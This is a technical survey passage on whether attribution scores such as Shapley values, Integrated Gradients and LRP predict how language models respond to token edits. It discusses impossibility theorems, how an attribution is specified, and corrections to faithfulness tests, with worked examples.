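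The adjustment requires the theorem's two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the range that the question covers, and the reference must give some weight to those values. Second, the class of models under consideration must include functions that behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Functions made of a few straight pieces are enough, and neural networks can represent these easily.

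### Why gradients succeed on local questions

A plain gradient is linear but not complete. It depends entirely on the function's shape at the input, and the construction varies that shape. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients give correct answers when the question is local enough.

How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its direction depends on the function's curvature. The slope of 0.75x² − x is +0.5 at x = 1 and changes by 1.5 for each unit of x, so it stays positive for any move of less than 0.5/1.5, or one third. The gradient therefore predicts correctly that the output rises when x goes from 1 to 1.3 and falls when x goes from 1 to 0.7. For the move from 1 to the reference, it predicts a fall of 0.5, but the output rises by 0.25. The complete score predicts that rise correctly but gets the direction of the small changes wrong.

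In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine what a user must know about the function for such predictions to be safe. Their user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its prediction at one input. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone left possible. This is a weak requirement, since an explanation can meet it without answering the user's question.

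Gradients don't meet this standard if the user knows only that the function is differentiable. They still fail if the user also knows a limit on how steep the function can be, or that it follows a straight line very closely, because a tiny wiggle at the input can give the gradient almost any value. They become informative once the user also knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change. For the curve above, that limit is 1.5, which guaranteed that the prediction was within a third of a unit.

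SHAP scores follow the same pattern, in that they are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees with a known maximum depth. They are uninformative even about models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, although they recover each feature's contribution to these models exactly. Knowing that a feature contributes 2 at its present value doesn't tell us what it would contribute at any other value, and the construction of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on the same gap. Explaining more inputs doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

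Günther and colleagues recommend giving users information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. A bound tight enough to be useful would be hard to establish for a large language model. In the earlier example of "fine" and "dull", the function would have to be well-behaved over the whole distance between the two words' embeddings.

### Trained networks and worst cases

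The sensitivity and specificity in the theorem are minimums over a class of models, so one difficult pair of models is enough to keep their sum at or below 1. A rule might still work for nearly every model that anyone trains.

In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the scores on networks trained in the ordinary way, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases, so the failure isn't confined to functions built for a proof. Methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input sometimes did better on the tabular data. But none of the networks was a language model, so the results can't show how often the scores would mislead someone who replaces words in a prompt.

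Another comparison suggests that how often scores fail varies widely across datasets. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those of their corrected scores, which depend on which features guarantee the prediction. They measured overlap from 0 to 1, giving the top few features the most weight. The average was 0.84 on the iris dataset and 0.70 on a small logic puzzle, but 0.05 on a set of insurance records and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for iris and the logic puzzle. The corrected scores don't measure the effect of a single change either, so this is only indirect evidence about whether SHAP predicts such effects.

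Sarpong and Commey defend the use of axioms on the ground that completeness is a theorem about a method, not a hypothesis about a particular dataset or architecture. That is an advantage when comparing methods, but it is also why completeness can't support a prediction. Completeness holds for every model, including both the curve and the line, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. If Shapley values do predict how a particular language model responds to edits, the evidence has to come from that model, for example from tests that delete its high-scored tokens.

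### From continuous features to tokens

The examples so far raise or lower a number slightly. A token can't go up by 0.1, so the corresponding question for text is what happens if another token replaces it. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that discrete inputs behave like continuous ones if the set of possible values is rich enough, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens offers many values.

For example, suppose that in each of two sentiment models, one word of a review adds an amount to the target score that doesn't depend on the other words. The reference is a mask token.

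| Token in that position | Model A adds | Model B adds |
|---|---|---|
| "fine" (the actual word) | 2 | 2 |
| Mask (the reference) | 1 | 1 |
| "dull" | −3 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give "fine" a score of 1 in each model. Replacing "fine" with "dull" lowers the target score by 5 in model A and has no effect in model B. The importance scores don't reflect this difference because they depend on two rows of the table, and the output for "dull" is in the third.

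The replacement effect with the mask is also 1 in both models, so it has the same limitation, even though replacement effects are not generally complete. An interventional score helps only if the analyst measures the change the question is about, in this case the swap to "dull".

An analyst could instead make "dull" the reference. The complete scores would then be 5 and 0, which tell the two models apart. But this works only because the word contributes separately. When tokens interact, two models can have the same complete scores and respond differently even to the replacement that serves as the reference. The earlier function for two redundant phrases, 3(a + b − ab), shows this beside a function that simply adds:

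| | 3(a + b − ab) | 1.5a + 1.5b |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both phrases | 3 | 3 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients and Shapley value of a | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss from deleting only a | 0 | 1.5 |

Suppose the question is whether deleting *a* from this prompt lowers the target score. It does when the phrases are additive but not when they are redundant, yet the importance scores are identical in both cases. For any rule based on those scores, the probabilities of being right about the two functions therefore sum to 1, as in the theorem. The strong claim is thus subject to the same bound even without continuous features, whereas a single deletion answers the question.

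Létoffé and colleagues give a discrete example that uses an average over inputs instead of a fixed reference. The model has two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), changing only x₁ moves the output from 1 to 1.5, and changing only x₂ has no effect. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. x₁ scores 0 because fixing it at 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 when x₂ is free but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 when x₂ is already fixed, and the two effects cancel. A second example, meant to answer the objection that such models are artificially abrupt, uses a continuous function of two real-valued features with a limit on how steeply it can change. The only feature that matters again scores 0, and the irrelevant one scores 0.5.

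Günther and colleagues' results apply less directly to text. They study tabular data and leave text and language models to future research. Several of their proofs also alter a function on arbitrarily small regions, which a set of discrete prompts doesn't have. Their closest example to tokens is a grid in which each cell has a single output value. SHAP is informative there when the data cover the whole grid, because the scores depend on the outputs in other cells. If the data lie only along the diagonal, so that two features always agree, SHAP is uninformative for functions with an average output of zero.

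A Shapley value for a token may well rule out some possible models, but not necessarily the ones that matter to the user. In the sentiment example, a score of 1 rules out every additive model in which "fine" and the mask contribute equally, but it does not constrain the effect of "dull".

### Whether completeness is too strict

One possible reply is that completeness was a bad requirement from the start. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call it "overly restrictive" to require both completeness and a score of zero for ignored features. For a function of one feature, the two requirements force the score to be the output at the input minus the output at the reference, which is why every method had to give −0.25 for the curve.

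They also show that completeness is contradictory unless it is defined relative to a fixed reference. For 0.75x² − x at x = 1, completeness requires a score of −0.25 with a reference of 0 and −1.25 with a reference of 2, so no single score can satisfy both.

Their own framework keeps only linearity from the usual axioms. It starts with functions that return 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it, because it is easier to agree on a sensible score for these. Almost any continuous model is close to a weighted sum of such functions, so linearity then determines the model's scores. With one natural choice of boxes, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly.

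A function of one feature has no other features to vary, so this score equals the output. The curve and the line again both score −0.25, so a score without completeness can still fail to predict the effect of raising x.

The framework also requires a method's scores to converge as one function approaches another. This excludes the gradient, because a tiny ripple in the function can change it greatly. However, it allows a score to be the difference between the outputs at two chosen inputs, such as f(1.1) − f(1), which is +0.06 for the curve and −0.03 for the line. In text, such a difference is a replacement effect. Critics of completeness are right that completeness forces an unhelpful score for questions about small increases, but the prediction succeeds because the two inputs are chosen to match the question.

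When a mixture-of-experts model switches experts along the path, the Integrated Gradients scores miss part of the total change in output, so they don't satisfy completeness. The theorem then doesn't apply to them, but failing completeness doesn't by itself make scores better predictors.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose that users state their question exactly, then answer it by running the model on suitable inputs. To learn whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, an analyst can raise the feature by several small amounts and compare the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs can answer such questions reliably, and they calculate how many are needed.

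The number of evaluations needed depends heavily on how many features the question involves. In their example with ten features, the method takes about 20,000 evaluations. For one feature, the same formula gives about 5. Running a large language model 20,000 times takes a lot of compute, but estimating Shapley values for a 1,000-token prompt from 100 random orders takes about five times as many runs.

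Most questions about a prompt take less computation. Testing whether replacing "France" with "Italy" changes the answer takes one extra run. Checking every possible replacement for "France" would take nearly 100,000 runs with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but a random sample can still be useful. If none of 300 replacements drawn at random changes the output, the analyst can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all possible replacements would. If rare but important replacements are a concern, the analyst can use the gradient's swap estimates to choose which ones to try first.

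Changing several tokens at once again requires a lot of computation. Ten tokens with ten alternatives each allow about 26 billion versions of a prompt, so the analyst has to sample them or narrow the question.

Running a model with "Italy" in place of "France" also doesn't establish what other replacements would do. Günther and colleagues prove that if a function can be arbitrarily complex, finding one input that is classified differently from the original reveals nothing about other inputs. The closest such input is informative, because every nearer input must have the original classification, but practical searches seldom guarantee that they have found the closest one.

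### Correlated features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a theorem with a similar name, but that theorem is about what happens to a ranking of features when developers retrain the same kind of model from a different random starting point. If two features carry nearly the same information, one model may rely mainly on the first and the next mainly on the second.

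A proof shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the scores of each model, stable if it is the same for all the models, and complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. "Complete" here does not mean that the scores sum to a total.

The proof starts with two trained models, one that gives income a higher score than debt and one that gives debt a higher score than income. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put debt first for the second model, which is a contradiction. The main assumption is that training can produce models with opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues show that we should expect this when the data and the training method treat the two features symmetrically.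 They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

Their remedy is to train many models, typically 25, and average the scores. Features with interchangeable roles then tend to tie, so the ranking becomes stable but no longer orders every pair of features.

Suppose that, in Janzing and colleagues' example of two inputs that always agree, one trained model returns x₁ and another returns x₂. The marginal Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0 for the first model, as shown earlier, and 0 and 0.5 for the second. Averaged across the two models, each input gets 0.25. This average is a fair summary of what models trained on these data tend to use, but it is wrong as a description of either model, since each uses only one of the inputs.

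The 2026 theorem is therefore about whether rankings agree between models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether the scores for one model predict how that model responds to a change. Neither result implies the other. With a single fixed model, faithfulness and stability no longer conflict, and a ranking can satisfy all three of the theorem's conditions while predicting the effects of changes badly. This is possible because faithfulness in the theorem requires only that the ranking match the method's own scores, which may not match the model's behaviour.

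Caraker and colleagues misdescribe the earlier theorem when they write that it proves "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties, and the theorem is about what users can infer from methods that have both.

The 2026 result matters when someone applies an explanation of one version of a language model to the next version. An auditor who finds that a model's recommendation depends on an applicant's postcode can't assume the same of a retrained version, which may rely on the street name instead. The strong claim concerns one model and one input, so after retraining the auditor has to repeat the test by replacing the postcode and running the new model.

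## Which output and which tokens a score refers to

A classifier gives one output for each input, so it is clear which output a score refers to. When a language model writes a recommendation, it predicts each token separately, using the tokens it has already written as input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes each step as a classification whose input grows with the answer. In a 200-token answer, the first token is the output of one prediction and an input to the other 199.

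Suppose the prompt is "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and the model writes "Le chien est noir". The word "black" makes "noir" likely because "noir" is its translation. The generated prefix, "Le chien est", also makes "noir" likely because it shows that the text is in French and that an adjective may come next. Whether the prefix belongs in an explanation of "noir" depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer.

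### The five elements of the Attribution Contract

Nguyen uses this translation to argue that analysts should state five choices, which together make up an Attribution Contract. They are the score being explained, what stays fixed, the target output, the process by which the model generates text, and the tokens eligible to receive a score. Three reasonable contracts for the example are:

| Element | Next token | Prompt only | Whole answer |
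|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of all four words |
| Held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | The whole translation |
| Target | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Process | Left to right | Left to right | Left to right |
| Eligible tokens | Prompt and prefix | Prompt | Prompt |

Tokens held fixed remain in the model's input, but the analyst doesn't vary them. In Nguyen's illustration with Integrated Gradients, most of the weight goes to "Le chien est" under the first contract and to "black" under the second.

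A score's description needs to include how the model produced the output, because some models don't write from left to right. Steerling-8B fills in masked positions over many stages, so an analyst can look for the stage that settled an answer on "Paris" by disturbing one stage at a time and measuring the change in the final answer's log-probability. The way a model produces its output can also affect the score's calculation, as when expert switching made Integrated Gradients incomplete.

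Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on 120 factual questions, using Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B with answers of up to 16 tokens. When every token was eligible, the generated prefix received 29% of the total on average, the question 25% and the system prompt (instructions before the question) 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker at the start of the text. These shares use the scores' absolute values, so negative scores count as much as positive ones. The prefix's share might well be different for longer answers.

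Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and scored only the prompt, which changed how the prompt's own tokens ranked. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and on average the two shared only 56% of their top five tokens.

For example, suppose the score for "noir" is 6 if the prompt contains "black" and either the word "French" in the prompt or the generated prefix indicates that the answer should be in French. Otherwise, the score is 0. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the score is 6 × black × (French + prefix − French × prefix).

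| Measure | "black" | "French" | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, prefix eligible | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, prefix fixed | 6 | 0 | – |
| Leave-one-out effect and gradient, prefix eligible | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When the prefix is eligible, some of the partial inputs lack it, and in those the language has to come from "French". Fixing the prefix removes that need. Leave-one-out effects and plain gradients are already computed with every other token in place, so fixing the prefix doesn't change their scores for the prompt.

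The choice of score also affects the ranking. Nguyen found a correlation of 0.62 between logit and probability rankings and 0.47 between log-probability and probability rankings, in addition to the 0.57 between logit and log-probability rankings mentioned earlier. Log-probability and probability can rank tokens differently, even though they always rise together, because Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path. At any single point on the path, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so the two rank the tokens identically. But the probability changes along the path, so the two scores give different weights to different parts of it.

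### Reading a next-token map as an account of the prompt

Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to use scores on the generated prefix to draw conclusions about the prompt. Suppose a model summarises a document and adds a false detail. A developer scores every token for its effect on the false word and finds that most of the weight is on the summary's preceding words and little is on the document. The developer would commit the fallacy by concluding that the document had nothing to do with the error.

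The map shows only which tokens helped predict the next one, and the preceding words of a sentence nearly always help. To learn which part of the document contributed to the false word, Nguyen would keep the summary written so far fixed and score only the document's tokens. This choice affects the repair, because the first map points to how the model continues its own text and the second points to a passage in the source.

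Nguyen's alternative also leaves out part of the document's influence. Because it holds the prefix fixed, it measures the document's direct effect on a false word but not any effect through earlier words of the summary. Suppose the document mentions a director called Maria Silva, and the summary says "the director, Maria Lopez". The model wrote "Maria" because of the document, and "Maria" may have led it to "Lopez". With "Maria" held fixed, the document may still get a low score for "Lopez". Nguyen acknowledges that such scores add up only to the prompt's contribution given the prefix. Walker and Ewetz similarly criticise existing methods for ignoring how generated tokens influence one another.

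### Rescoring the original answer or generating a new one

Deleting or replacing a token doesn't remove the ambiguity. After editing the prompt, the analyst can either measure how likely the original answer has become or let the model write a new one. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The analyst replaces "France" with "Italy" in the question and rescores the original answer, with these invented log-probabilities:

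| Part of the original answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of" | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "France" | −0.1 | −7.0 |
| "is" | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "Paris" | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Whole answer | −0.4 | −7.4 |

The effect on "Paris" is only 0.1, because the model still reads "The capital of France is" just before it. The effect on the whole answer is 7.0, nearly all of it from the word "France". If the model writes a new answer, it will presumably say "The capital of Italy is Rome". The strong claim about "France" is therefore true, although the replacement effect on "Paris", the word a user cares about, is close to zero.

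Rescoring can also exaggerate an effect. If an edit leads the model to write "Paris is the French capital", the answer means the same thing, but the log-probability of the original wording may fall sharply. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) identifies this weakness in scores based on the log-probability of a fixed sentence.

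Generating new answers avoids both problems, but the analyst must then turn text into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) calls functions that do this "scalarizers". They are essential when a model returns only text. Naudot and colleagues, for instance, measured how similar each new answer was to the original. The explanation then depends on the similarity measure, which might treat "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" as almost the same answer.

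Shapley values can be computed for either the original text or a newly generated answer, since they require only a number for each coalition. Gradients can't be computed through the generation of a new answer, because choosing one token over another is a discrete step with no useful derivative. In practice, a gradient score for generated text therefore describes the original text.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) proposes another score based on the original response. To score a prompt token, divide the response's probability given the full prompt by its average probability when that token could be anything in the vocabulary, then take the logarithm. The average weights each possible token by the probability the model assigns it in that position, given the rest of the prompt.

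Like fluent replacements, this weighting gives predictable tokens low scores. If the rest of a prompt makes "France" 90% likely, the average is at least 0.9 times the probability of "Paris" with "France" in place, so the score for "France" cannot exceed −ln(0.9), about 0.105, however unlikely "Paris" would be with any other word. A token may therefore score low because it was easy to guess, even if replacing it would reverse the answer. Shilpika and colleagues also report how uncertain the model is about each prompt token, which helps identify such cases.

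### Why this token and not that one

Even a single generated token reflects several decisions at once. After "Can you stop the dog from", a model that writes "barking" has chosen a verb ending in "-ing", something that dogs do, and something that people might want to stop. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate these decisions by explaining why the model predicted one token instead of a named rival. The target score is the logit of the actual token minus the logit of the rival. Invented leave-one-out effects show how this works:

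| Word removed | "barking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| "stop" | 1 | 0 | 2 |

"From" has the largest effect on "barking", but it supports "barking", "crying" and "walking" equally, so it doesn't explain the choice between them. "Dog" best explains the choice of "barking" over "crying", and "stop" best explains the choice over "walking". Yin and Neubig found the same pattern in GPT-2's maps, where the ordinary map often highlighted the last word before the prediction, while the contrastive maps highlighted "dog" and "stop".

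They also tested two models on sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". Contrastive scores generally ranked the known word higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores didn't always do better than random numbers. This is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness, because the models may not rely on the word that a grammarian would choose.

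In a further test, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Contrastive versions of the explanations raised accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% for Gradient×Input and from 63.1% to 64.6% for erasure. Yin and Neubig report both gains as statistically significant, but the gains are small.

Applying the idea to real mistakes requires a suitable alternative token. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied failures on four benchmarks covering instructions, mathematics, coding and longer tasks for AI agents. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would put the model back on a correct course. They also required the wrong token's logit to be at least 1 higher than the alternative's, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.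 About a fifth of the 926 failures met these conditions, with the share ranging from 17% to 41% across the benchmarks. The findings may not hold for mistakes that build up gradually or have no single correction.

One prompt forbade commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where " and" would have obeyed the instruction. Tan and colleagues scored the prompt with a method that passes the logit difference between the two tokens back through the network, layer by layer. The word "commas" did not count against the comma in Qwen3-0.6B, but it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. Score maps like this gave a visible clue in most of the selected cases on three benchmarks, but many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one such error, the model preferred "0" to "1" as the next digit after "1.4" while calculating 1.0175²⁰. This kind of error may come from the calculation inside the network,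 in which case no word in the prompt would account for it.

A contrastive score limits the strong claim to one pair of outputs. A high score for "dog" with "crying" as the alternative output is a reason to test replacing "dog" with "baby", but it doesn't show whether that replacement would make the model prefer "walking".

### When the answer varies from run to run

If a model samples its answers at random, its answers before and after an edit to the prompt can differ even when the edit has no effect. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "Lyon" 10% of the time, both before and after an edit. If we sampled one answer from each prompt, the two would differ 18% of the time.

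*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore compares whole sets of answers. Its method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and collects many answers to the original and edited prompts. It turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The effect size is twice the average distance between answers to different prompts, minus the sum of the average distances within the two sets. If the distances are 0.30 between the sets and 0.20 and 0.22 within them, the effect is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18. If the edit does nothing, all three averages should be about equal and the effect close to zero. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce an effect at least this large.

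Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the limit of ever smaller changes, much as the gradient position does, but they measure the effect of actually replacing a word. Because the replacements are near neighbours, a word whose neighbours are mostly synonyms can score low even though replacing it with its opposite would reverse the answer.

In a medical example from Rauba and colleagues, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. They took this to confirm that the model was stable, but a test that uses too few answers can miss a real effect, so the result is weaker evidence than they suggest. In another experiment, they compared the word rankings of seven models. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a rank correlation of only 0.14, and the highest correlation between any two models was 0.44. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, since the correlation between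 GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fluctuated when there were few answers per prompt and settled as the number grew.

### When the model already knows what the context says

A passage can support an answer but have almost no effect on it if the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage that correctly says a command works in version 1 of the pandas programming library. If the model already knows this, deleting the passage has little effect on the answer.

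Researchers fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from those documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, AttriBoT and TokenShapley, ranked the passages for each model before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the lowest agreement was close to chance.

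Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method would give a supporting passage the same credit whether or not the model already knew its content. This requirement is reasonable for a citation, but not for the strong claim. If the fine-tuned model gives the same answer without the passage, its answer doesn't depend on the passage, and the lower score is correct because fine-tuning changed the model. The changed ranking may also mean little if most effects are now so small that their order is nearly arbitrary.

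They are right that a low score is ambiguous. When they adapted the methods to label each passage as already learned or new, accuracy stayed near chance (50%), with a best result of 52%. Even perfect accuracy would have shown only where a passage came from, because the correct labels don't record whether the model used it.

A similar ambiguity arises when two phrases in a prompt state the same fact, but here one copy is in the model's weights, where editing the prompt can't delete it. An analyst can first ask the question with no passages. If the answer stays the same, the model may not need any of them. The analyst can also replace a true statement in a passage with a false one. If the model then repeats the false statement, its answer responds to that passage, even though deleting the passage had no effect.

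### What to report with a score

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that report attributions. The first five determine what a score claims. Here they are filled in for the effect of "France" on "Paris" in the question about capitals:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, input and target score | A named model, the full question, and the log-probability of "Paris" |
| Features, grouping and display | Whole words, with positive and negative signs kept |
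| Reference | "Italy" in place of "France" |
| Value function or rule for changing the input | Replace one word and keep the rest of the question |
| Path or choice of coalitions | None, because the test changes only the full prompt |

The colours in a token map can hide whether it shows signed scores or absolute values, which changes what the map means. Two tokens with scores of +3 and −3 have a net effect of zero in an additive model, but a map of absolute values makes both look equally important.

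The other five items help a reader decide how far to trust a score. They are the axioms the method satisfies, its approximation error and randomness, basic checks that the scores depend on the model and data, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known ways the method can fail.

Sarpong and Commey designed the list for models with a single numerical output, and they treat attribution for large language models as an open problem. For generated text, the analyst also has to report which generated tokens stayed fixed and whether the model wrote a new answer. In the question about capitals, the log-probability of "Paris" after the edit is −0.2 if the answer still begins "The capital of France is". It might be −8 if the model has written a new answer that begins "The capital of Italy is". The effect of the replacement is 0.1 in the first case and 7.9 in the second, but the five entries in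 the table are consistent with both.

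## How well the scores match measured effects in language models

The proof and small-network experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues don't show how well importance scores predict the effects of changing a language model's input tokens. An analyst can test this by computing the scores, changing some tokens, running the model again and checking whether changes to high-scored tokens affect the output more than changes to others. There are several such tests, and a scoring method that does well on one can do badly on another.

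### What the main tests reward

A deletion curve records the target score as tokens are removed one at a time, highest importance score first. An earlier fall in the target score is a better result. An insertion curve starts with every token absent and records the target score as tokens are restored in the same order, so an earlier rise is better.

Comprehensiveness is the loss from removing the top-scored tokens, and a large loss suggests that the output depends on them as a group. Sufficiency is the loss when only those tokens remain, and a small loss suggests that they are enough to produce the output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) runs both tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, calling them "disruption" and "recovery" and replacing the removed tokens with zero vectors.

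Other researchers correlate each token's score with its leave-one-out effect. Like the strong claim, this test concerns individual tokens. In planted-cue tests, researchers add a cue with a known influence to the prompt, such as a password the model has to repeat, and check whether it gets a high score.

The earlier five-token function, 3(a + b − ab) + c·d² + min(1, 2e), shows how far these tests can diverge. Tokens a and b state the same fact. Deleting the tokens in order of each score, with ties in alphabetical order, gives these results:

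| Score | Order of deletion | Loss after each deletion | Average loss | Correlation with leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | c, d, e, a, b | 1, 1, 2, 2, 5 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | d, c, a, b, e | 1, 1, 1, 4, 5 | 2.4 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | a, b, e, d, c | 0, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3.4 | −0.89 |
| Shapley value | a, b, e, c, d | 0, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3.4 | −0.91 |

The Shapley value has the best possible deletion curve, with an average loss of 3.4, the highest that any order of deletion can reach. But it has a strongly negative correlation with the effects of deleting single tokens. The leave-one-out scores match these effects exactly, yet they have the worst deletion curve of the four because they put the two redundant tokens last. A deletion curve measures the effect of deleting a growing group of tokens, so a good curve is not evidence for the strong claim.

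### Corrections to the tests

Researchers often summarise a deletion curve by its average loss, as in the table. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2025) shows that this average depends on the model as well as on the scores. Suppose that one model's output is the sum of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for its four input words, and another's is the sum of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Because the models only add these numbers, the numbers are the correct scores. Deleting the words from highest score to lowest gives an average loss of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second result looks better only because that model relies mostly on one word.

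Their correction finds the lowest and highest averages that any deletion order could produce for the model and input, then rescales the actual average so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Both sets of correct scores then get 1. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible average was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so an average of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models without this correction.

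Normalisation often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed how the methods ranked within one model. It also doesn't change the kind of effect the test measures. In the five-token example, the possible averages range from 1.8 to 3.4, so the leave-one-out effects score only 0.25 after normalisation, even though they are exact.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct a different bias. Some recent tests use each score, scaled from 0 to 1, as the probability of keeping that word, and replace dropped words with zero vectors. A method with higher average scores therefore keeps more of the text. In film reviews given to Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, Integrated Gradients kept 18 and Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores then got a better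 sufficiency result than all the established methods in the comparison, including Integrated Gradients (0.132 against 0.089, where higher is better).

Huang and Chan raise every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected number of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep 1.5 words on average, and squaring them reduces this to 1.07. They repeat the test for many target numbers of words and average the results.

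With this correction, Integrated Gradients beat random scores on sufficiency for both models tested, by 0.504 to 0.427 and 0.458 to 0.365, averaged over five datasets. On comprehensiveness, it beat them by 0.864 to 0.779 for one model and tied at 0.499 for the other. More than half of the 0.085 difference came from one dataset.

Huang and Chan also report that the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. They leave open whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Setting most of a text's embeddings to zero may also contribute, since the result is unlike anything the models saw in training.

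### Integrated Gradients against random order

Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients on the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B by deleting 12 input tokens in order of their scores in one test and restoring them in that order in another. Each test compared the area under the resulting curve with the results for five random orders. Integrated Gradients beat random order for 91% of the generated tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. Its advantage over random order correlated only weakly with the completeness error (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

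Random order is a weak baseline, however, and a percentage of wins doesn't show how large the wins were. Some of the advantage could also come from formatting tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, which together received over a third of the total score. Deleting that marker may disrupt the model's answer to any question, which would count as a success for the ranking without showing which words of the question mattered.

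Scores also tend to match measured effects less closely over a whole prompt than for a few prominent tokens. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients scores with the measured effects of editing tokens in Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token of ten sampled responses. The paper suggests this is because most tokens have scores close to zero, so noise strongly affects their order. The difference between two pale words in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that one matters more than the other.

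### Cheap approximations of leave-one-out effects

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether scores that take little compute can replace leave-one-out effects. It focuses on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each layer divides the score it receives among its inputs, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. Like a gradient, LRP takes one forward and one backward pass.

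One version, AttnLRP, divides the score between the attention weights and the information that those weights select. Another, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns the whole score to the information. The researchers applied both to BERT classifiers of film reviews, using short sentences from SST and long reviews from IMDB. They measured leave-one-out effects by blocking attention to one token at a time.

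The table also gives a gap between deletion curves, which is the average output when the lowest-scored tokens are deleted first minus the average when the highest-scored tokens are deleted first. A larger gap is better.

| Score | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
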